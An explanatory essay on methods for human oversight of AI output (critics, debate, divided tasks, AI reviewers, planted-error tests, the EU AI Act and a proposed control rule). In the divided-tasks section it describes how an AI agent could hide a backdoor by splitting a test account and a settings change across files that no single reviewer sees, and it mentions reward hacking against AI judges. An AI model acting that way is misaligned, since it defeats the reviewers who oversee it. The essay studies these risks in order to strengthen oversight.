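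Critics therefore help most when the reviewer wouldn't have noticed a flaw but can easily confirm it, for example by running the code on an input that should make it fail. The reviewer still has to decide when to believe an AI, and may take a critic finding no flaws as proof that the output is sound. It is unclear whether critics will keep up with the models they check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work finding that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise.

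### Debate compared with a single persuasive adviser

A critic only attacks an answer, whereas in debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models each defend a different answer and attack the other's. The method should favour the truth if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 19 people, most of them from a university debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story that the judge couldn't see, then defended different answers to a question about it. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge questioned them, estimated how likely each answer was to be right, and decided when to end the debate.

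The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because consultancy was added partway through.

A more skilled adviser can make the judge less accurate. When the adviser is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is

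½ × (share of right advice accepted) + ½ × (share of wrong advice rejected)

Suppose half of an adviser's advice is right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right advice and rejects 58% of the wrong advice. The judge's accuracy is then 74%. With a more persuasive adviser, the judge might accept 96% of the right advice but reject only 40% of the wrong advice, and accuracy would fall to 68%. People already accept most right advice, so extra persuasiveness can reduce accuracy more than it can improve it. If the adviser were so persuasive that the judge accepted everything, accuracy would fall to 50%.

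In a debate, the honest side becomes more persuasive too. Michael and colleagues found that 46% of judges' errors in debates happened because the honest debater had missed a useful argument or piece of evidence, a mistake a better debater would make less often. In consultancies, 52% of errors happened because the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence, which a better adviser would do more often. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate and consultancy gave similar results, perhaps because it wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

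Khan and colleagues then used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again with a text the judge couldn't read. Making the debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy, as the theory predicts.

Two newer experiments tested human judges on real-world facts.

| Experiment | What the debaters had | Judges' accuracy with debate | With a single adviser |
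|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | A story hidden from the judge | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources on COVID-19 | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Only what the model already knew | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.3% before, 48.8% after |

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. A single adviser changed the judges' overall accuracy only slightly, because two large effects mostly offset each other. The study's figures imply that a correct adviser raised accuracy from about 62% to 84%, while a wrong one lowered it from about 61% to 37%. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, about half gave it up.

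Debate helped people with mainstream views most. They finished 15.2 percentage points more accurate than with a single adviser. The advantage for sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate using Claude Opus 4.5 and unfamiliar scientific topics, such as the risks of building mirror-image bacteria. Judges improved by 16 points after reading a debate but finished at only 57.6%, when guessing would give 50%. They had started below 50%, and the study deliberately included many people with false beliefs. The debate group also started ten points lower than the single-adviser group, which left it more room to improve.

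### How far debate depends on hidden information

Debate helped most when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't and could prove what it contained. Carro and colleagues' result suggests that people can gain something from debate without such an advantage, but the evidence from AI judges is mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate without hidden information did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Carro and colleagues' own tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance.

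Part of the benefit may therefore come from the quotations. Two debaters search a text for opposing reasons and show the judge the best evidence from each side. This would help explain why two opposing fact-checks gave no clear benefit in the study by Jain and colleagues, whose participants could search the web themselves.

Beating a single adviser is also a low standard, because the adviser in these experiments is wrong half the time. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and judges of a debate pick the right side 84% of the time whether or not the AI was right. Among 1,000 outputs, the judges would catch 84 of the 100 errors but overturn 144 right answers, so accuracy would fall from 90% to 84%. Debate would still be worthwhile if missing an error did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as overturning a right answer, as it often does in safety work. This calculation is probably optimistic,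 since the AI's remaining errors may be unusually hard to expose.

An organisation that uses debate should have several people vote separately. In Carro and colleagues' study, the accuracy of group votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve it further. Judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgements. These made up only 27.6% of the total, and it would make sense to escalate the rest.

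Debate addresses one-sided persuasion because the reviewer no longer has to think of the objections. It doesn't help if neither side finds the flaw, which could easily happen when both debaters are copies of the same model. The experiments always included one right answer, but a real plan and its main alternative may both be bad, so a reviewer should be able to reject both.

The two models can instead work through their disagreement together. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this raised the accuracy of the weakest AI judges by 6.3% compared with debate, but made stronger judges slightly worse. A human reviewer might resemble the weak judges. But if the two models agree on a wrong answer, the reviewer again hears only one side.

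Developers can also use debate during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in how an AI judge scored them. This doesn't settle whether human judges would be as hard to exploit. Carro and colleagues also cite another experiment in which debaters learned to exploit an AI judge.

### Divided tasks

In a debate, the reviewer must still judge the whole question. Dividing the task avoids this. Someone splits the question into parts, a person or a model answers each part, and someone combines the answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a version called iterated amplification, which trains a model on a hard question by combining answers to easier ones.

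The results with people are discouraging so far. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people caught fewer errors when an AI answered the parts it was confident about. People handled only the remaining parts, so the study is not a fair test of a process in which they check every part.

Splitting a question into parts can introduce errors. Suppose a team judges whether a software update is safe to install by asking reviewers whether the code passes its tests, whether it slows the system down and whether it exposes passwords. The reviewers could answer all three questions correctly and still approve an update that makes old backups unreadable, because nobody asked about backups. Checking the list of questions for gaps may require as much expertise as answering the original question.

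Another problem is that small error rates add up when the answers are combined. Suppose a report has 20 parts, and the organisation rejects it if a reviewer rejects any of them. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct parts, and these mistakes are independent, they will reject 33% of correct reports (1 − 0.98²⁰). Even if they catch 80% of the faulty reports, this would be less accurate than accepting every report from an AI that is right 90% of the time. To match that accuracy, they could wrongly reject no more than about 0.5% of correct parts. Ignoring isolated objections would reduce the false alarms but also let through any report with a single fatal flaw.

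Repeated checks of the same claim can reduce the chance of accepting a false one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes accepting a claim only because of the checks it has passed, each of which has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most one half, a false claim will pass ten checks in a row no more than about once in 1,000 times. The limit has to hold whatever happened in earlier checks, because the AI's answers can influence which questions come next.

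Deception is harder to see in a divided task because each part may look harmless on its own. Suppose an AI agent adds a test account to a program and, in another file, changes a setting so that test accounts work on the live system. One reviewer sees a normal convenience for developers, and another sees a routine settings change. Only someone who reads both files will notice that the agent has given itself a way in. If the agent also decides how to divide the work, it could make sure that no reviewer sees both.

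Dividing a task suits reviewers who understand the material but can't take in all of it at once. Reviewers can still over-rely on the AI when judging each part, and they may also put too much trust in how the task was divided. The organisation should choose the parts without help from the AI under review, and have at least one person look for harmful connections between them.

### Whether AI reviewers could replace the person

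All three methods still need a person's time, which is one reason to consider letting an AI give the verdict as well. The strongest evidence in favour comes from academic peer review. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with well-paid experts who had reviewed 124 draft papers for a Harvard service. Authors and former journal editors considered the experts' reviews unusually good.

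GPT-5.5, a different company's model, judged each pair of reviews twice, once in each order, and the AI's review counted as the winner only if it ranked higher both times. King and Worthington report that the AI's review won in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect of the review. The AI's reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that three former editors who didn't know that an AI had written any of the reviews preferred the AI's in 26 of 30 judgements.

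Critics object mainly to how the study measured quality. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, points out that AI models think alike, so GPT-5.5 may have favoured Claude's reviews. Li adds that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that an AI also chose the aspects on which the reviews were compared, and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects.

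King and Worthington found that the AI's advantage remained when they rewrote the human reviews in an AI's style and when they compared only reviews of similar length. GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews in the main comparison, but when it could also read the paper, it still preferred the AI's review in at least 132 of 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). These checks make it unlikely that style alone explains the result, but they can't rule out that Claude and GPT-5.5 share the same idea of what is worth criticising.

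Results are less one-sided when authors judge the reviews. Li describes one study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In another, at a conference that gave AI reviews to about 23,000 papers, authors preferred the AI's reviews on more criteria but complained that they nitpicked and judged the big picture poorly. King and Worthington's results also concern how well a review helps an author, as Turner notes, and not whether a journal should accept the paper, which is the verdict an oversight plan needs.

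Even if one AI reviewer is better than one person, adding more AI reviewers may help little. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), by Wei and colleagues, had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine learning conferences. A single model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another person did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

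A standard formula shows why correlation matters so much. If *n* equally accurate reviewers make errors with correlation *ρ*, their average score is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and no number of extra reviewers could be worth more than 3.3.

Even when pooled, the eight models' reviews also missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none both made the models' judgements independent and improved their scores.

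Relying on AI reviews also affected the final decision. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that nine AI decision-makers unanimously disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. Some of this gap arises because the conferences had based their decisions on the human reviews. The study measures agreement with people throughout, so real flaws that only the models noticed don't count in their favor.

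Other studies have found similar signs of shared habits. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that AI reviewers drew more than half of their criticisms from papers' appendices, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers, although the humans reviewed papers from earlier years. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann et al., 2026) found that AI reviewers agreed with one another too much, and that having an AI rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores. This is a serious weakness in a safety check, since a model could learn to write in the style its AI reviewers score highly.

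Ghafouri's hospital study found the same overlap in a task much closer to overseeing an agent. Ghafouri created 416 faulty runs by inserting a single error into each of several copies of 193 correct runs, then measured how much more often a checker flagged a faulty version than the correct one. The difference was 81 percentage points for the best model and about 85 for all six combined. The models caught 49% of misreported values on average, but a majority vote caught only 35%, because most of the models tended to miss the same ones.

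Adding a different kind of check helped more. A simple program that compared the agent's actions with fixed rules caught 71% of the errors, while a majority vote of the models caught 87%. Together they caught 97%. The program missed every case in which the agent ordered the wrong test or drug with a valid but incorrect code, all of which the majority vote caught. The program caught many of the misreported values that the models missed. The 97% does not account for the program's false alarms, because Ghafouri started only with runs that the program had marked as correct.

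An organisation that already has several AI reviewers should usually add a different kind of check before adding another model. Where nobody can write suitable rules, a person could judge the output before reading the AI reviews. In Wei and colleagues' study, people raised many concerns that all eight models missed.

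## Testing a review process and writing the rule that requires it

An organisation won't know how many errors its mix of people, programs and AI critics catches in its own work until it measures this. Many airports test their luggage screeners with software that adds images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real bags, because real weapons are so rare that screeners seldom find out how well they would spot one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport spotted 88% of these planted threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

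### A test in six steps

An organisation can test the people who review AI output in much the same way.

1. **State which errors reviewers must catch.** "Harmful actions" is too vague to test, but "commands that delete data without a backup" is specific enough. The list should include things that are missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every reviewer missed were all places where information had been deleted. People may well have the same weakness, and a test without omissions would hide it.

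2. **Plant known errors among ordinary outputs.** Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, recommends matched pairs, in which a verified case and a faulty one differ by exactly one fact. If reviewers reject the faulty version more often, the changed fact is the likely reason. Each reviewer should see only one version. If the output is a command, the software must also stop it from running when a reviewer approves it.

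3. **Compare unassisted review, assisted review and the deference baseline.** The organisers should assign reviewers to the first two at random. The deference baseline needs no reviewers, but it should use the AI's real error rate. If the organisers make 10% of the test outputs wrong, accepting everything will score 90% in the test, even if the AI is right 99% of the time in normal use.

4. **Report the catch rate and the false override rate separately.** In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If every objection had overturned a rating, their review would have raised average accuracy only for an AI that was right less than about 81% of the time.

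5. **Repeat the test with harder errors and stronger models.** Keeping some of the old errors shows whether the reviewers have changed. New errors, based on mistakes the latest model has really made, show whether the reviewers are keeping up with it.

6. **Decide in advance what result would end reliance on review.** An organisation might decide that if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted dangerous commands, the agent will lose permission to run such commands. After a bad result, it is tempting to blame the test instead.

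### How many errors to plant

Suppose reviewers catch 37 of 100 planted errors. The 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 28% to 47%. With 400 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to roughly 32% to 42%. The organisation would need about 230 planted errors for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 37% to 25% between one model and the next.

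A pass mark should allow for this uncertainty. If a safety plan requires reviewers to catch at least 80% of errors, catching 80 out of 100 isn't convincing evidence that they will. They would have to catch 88 for the whole interval to lie above 80%.

These figures assume that the 100 judgements are independent. If ten reviewers each judge the same ten errors, one unusually obvious error can add ten catches to the total. With a correlation of 0.3 between judgements of the same error, the 100 judgements provide only as much information as about 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 22% to 56%. Planting many different errors is therefore better than showing a few errors to many people.

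Measuring the catch rate on natural errors takes far more work than measuring it on planted errors, because the organisers already know where the planted ones are. If 1% of an AI's outputs are wrong, finding 100 errors means examining about 10,000 outputs. Someone would also have to examine them more carefully than the reviewers did to avoid missing the same errors.

Measuring the false override rate requires a large, separate sample when the AI is very accurate. For an AI that is right 99% of the time and reviewers who catch 37% of its errors, the break-even false override rate was 0.37%. To be 95% confident that reviewers stay below that rate, the organisers would have to see them judge about 810 correct outputs without wrongly rejecting any.

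### How planted errors can mislead

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images in which software had planted a threat. The screeners judged that 34% showed a visible editing flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag. The researchers warn that screeners may learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons.

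The same thing could happen with AI output if, for example, an engineer inserts a bug in a different coding style from the rest of the program. Suppose 34 of 100 planted errors are so artificial that everyone notices them. A score of 37 would then mean that reviewers had caught only three of the 66 realistic errors. Before the test, the organisers could ask a few experts who won't take part to tell planted errors from natural ones. If the experts can do so without checking the substance, the planted errors need to be more realistic.

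The wording of the task can also reveal that it is a test. Lavinda asked a chatbot to evaluate five faulty sets of chemistry results, and it identified the intended fault in three. It found the other two after being told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. This was a very small trial with an AI, but people would probably look harder after such a hint too. Reviewers should therefore get the same instructions during the test as on an ordinary day.

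People miss more errors when errors are rare, so an organisation that tests reviewers by planting 100 errors among 900 correct outputs will probably overestimate how many they normally catch. If 1% of ordinary outputs are wrong, spreading the planted errors over 10,000 of them raises the share of wrong outputs to only about 2%. This test takes much longer, but reviewers can do it as part of their normal work.

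Airports continually plant fake threats, partly to keep screeners alert and give them feedback. An organisation could plant AI errors in the same way. The measured catch rate would then reflect reviewers' normal working conditions, but it would no longer apply if the organisation stopped planting errors.

Even a careful test covers only the kinds of error its organisers thought of. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects they later discover in AI-generated work, how serious each one was, how long it took to find and whether a person had reviewed the output. If most of these defects are of kinds the organisers never planted, the list of errors in the first step needs to change. The record can't replace planted errors, because it leaves out defects nobody has found yet.

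### The EU's duty of human oversight

Few laws that require human review also require evidence of this kind. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it treats as high-risk, such as those that score exams or sort job applications. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

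These requirements don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules this year, partly because technical standards weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. By October, only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had come out. Providers who follow a published standard can presume they comply with the matching requirement, so a standard that included a planted-error test could still make compliance with Article 14 measurable.

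A duty to make people aware of automation bias may achieve little without a test of the review process, as the failed warnings in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study suggest. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce, and that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the employer usually decides how many cases each reviewer must clear in an hour.

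Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Normally, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person caught half of the false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only a quarter. But a blurred photograph might fool both, so the number of reviewers is a poor guide to how many errors they will catch. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

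### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents and concluded that most evidence shows people generally can't do the oversight these policies depend on. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and to avoid blame when those systems fail.

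One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin court case about a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the program's score, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld this defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score can't change any decision, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's worries about errors and bias remain.

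Detroit police arrested a man solely because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the main responsibility lies with the people who chose and supplied such a system, and that requiring a person to check each match helped them avoid that responsibility.

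Later evidence supports the idea that human review can make a system look legitimate whether or not the review works. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to judge legal decisions made by a person, an algorithm, or a person who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human judge. Giving a person the final say removed this gap, even when that person barely examined the recommendation, although among Black liberals it only narrowed the gap. Public confidence in a reviewed system is therefore poor evidence that the review works.

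Green proposes that governments make an agency justify using an algorithm at all and show that people can oversee it, rather than simply remove the reviewers. The agency would test the arrangement in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. The public would have to approve the agency's report before the system was used, and the agency would keep monitoring the reviewers afterwards. The six-step test could supply much of this evidence.

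### Review as a right of appeal

Supporters of human review can reply that catching errors isn't its only purpose. Someone refused a benefit may want to tell an official about a hospital stay missing from the data. The official doesn't have to find the mistake unaided, because the applicant points it out. Manheim and Homewood treat such appeals as a remedy for past mistakes, distinct from control, which is meant to prevent them. Poor results on planted errors are therefore not a reason to abolish appeals.

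Green objects that appeals come after the harm, and that many people lack the knowledge or means to use them. This can be measured too. If an AI wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10% of them appeal, and 60% of the appeals succeed, only 60 people end up with the right decision. A government may still owe people who were refused a hearing as a matter of justice, but it shouldn't describe the hearing as general protection against the AI's errors.

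Another argument for human review is that someone must be accountable for the decision, but that person doesn't have to be the one who clicks "approve". A law could make a named senior official accountable for choosing the system and for its test results, which would address Green's worry about blaming junior staff.

Requiring evidence before adoption could also block an AI that would improve on current practice. Green acknowledges that algorithms often predict better than public servants, and cites one child welfare agency whose staff did override many of an algorithm's errors. A fair test would therefore also measure how often officials make mistakes without any AI, because rejecting an AI that would reduce those mistakes also does harm.

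### When reviewers make decisions less fair

Human review can make AI decisions less fair, although many people hope it will make them fairer. Green cites research in which American judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so introducing the scores widened racial disparities in pretrial detention. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) examines the connection between human review and fairness under the AI Act.

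Reviewers can also create unfairness by correcting some errors more fully than others. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) tested this in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which was three points too low or too high. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right, so they could easily work out the fair mark. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

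| Proposed mark | Average distance from the fair mark after review, "colleague" label | Same, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Review helped in every case, since accepting the proposed mark would have left it three points out. But when the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The remaining error was 22% larger than with the "colleague" label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. For lenient marks, the label made no clear difference.

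Review might therefore help a student less when an AI, rather than a teacher, has marked the work too harshly. The teachers' ratings suggest they saw a strict AI as more competent, although they gave these ratings only after marking. Real grading has no such checklist, so the difference could be larger or smaller in practice.

Review can make decisions unfair if reviewers correct the AI's mistakes more often for some groups than for others. Suppose an AI wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants from each of two towns. If reviewers correct 70% of these mistakes for one town and 40% for the other, 3% of qualified applicants from the first town are still rejected, compared with 6% from the second. Review has helped both towns but created a gap that the AI alone didn't have. A test should therefore report catch rates separately for harsh and lenient errors, and for each group of people affected.

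### A measurable duty to keep humans in control

On 30 November 2026, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails he wants in an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. One is that AI does what people want, and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The others concern openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The announcement includes no threshold or test for any of the four, but UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

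A duty based only on reviewers' catch rates would not cover most of what AI agents do. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. They calculate that people read at most about one in a million of all records. Those 50 are probably among the most worrying, because other software filters the flags first. But reviewers could correctly judge every record they read and still miss nearly everything the software wrongly filtered out.

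The organisers of the test should therefore plant failures in the agents' activity itself and count how many the reviewers recognise and stop. Suppose they plant 1,000 failures. If monitors flag 90% of them, a tenth of the flagged cases reach reviewers, and reviewers recognise half of those, they will stop 45 of the 1,000. Training reviewers to recognise every failure they see would only raise this to 90. The organisation would gain far more by sending reviewers more of the cases that contain failures, or by letting the monitors block actions themselves.

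A rule that gave Burnham's guardrail some content might read as follows:

> For each type of serious failure named in advance, a developer must show that its oversight process detects and stops at least a set share of planted cases within a set time, and wrongly stops no more than a set share of normal activity. The developer must report separately how many cases people and software stopped. An independent body must choose the planted cases, keep them secret and repeat the test for each major new model. A developer that fails may not let its AI act in that area without prior approval until it passes.

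The thresholds should depend on how much harm a missed failure could do. Reporting human and automated stops separately would show how much control people exercise, without encouraging developers to switch off useful monitors. The penalty in the last sentence, requiring approval for every action, would achieve little if the same reviewers had just failed the test. For the most serious failures, forbidding the action altogether would be safer.

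To plant errors and score the answers, someone also has to know which outputs are wrong. Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself in ways that people can't fully understand. If AI research reaches that point, experts could still plant errors in work they understand, but the results wouldn't show how well anyone could oversee the rest.
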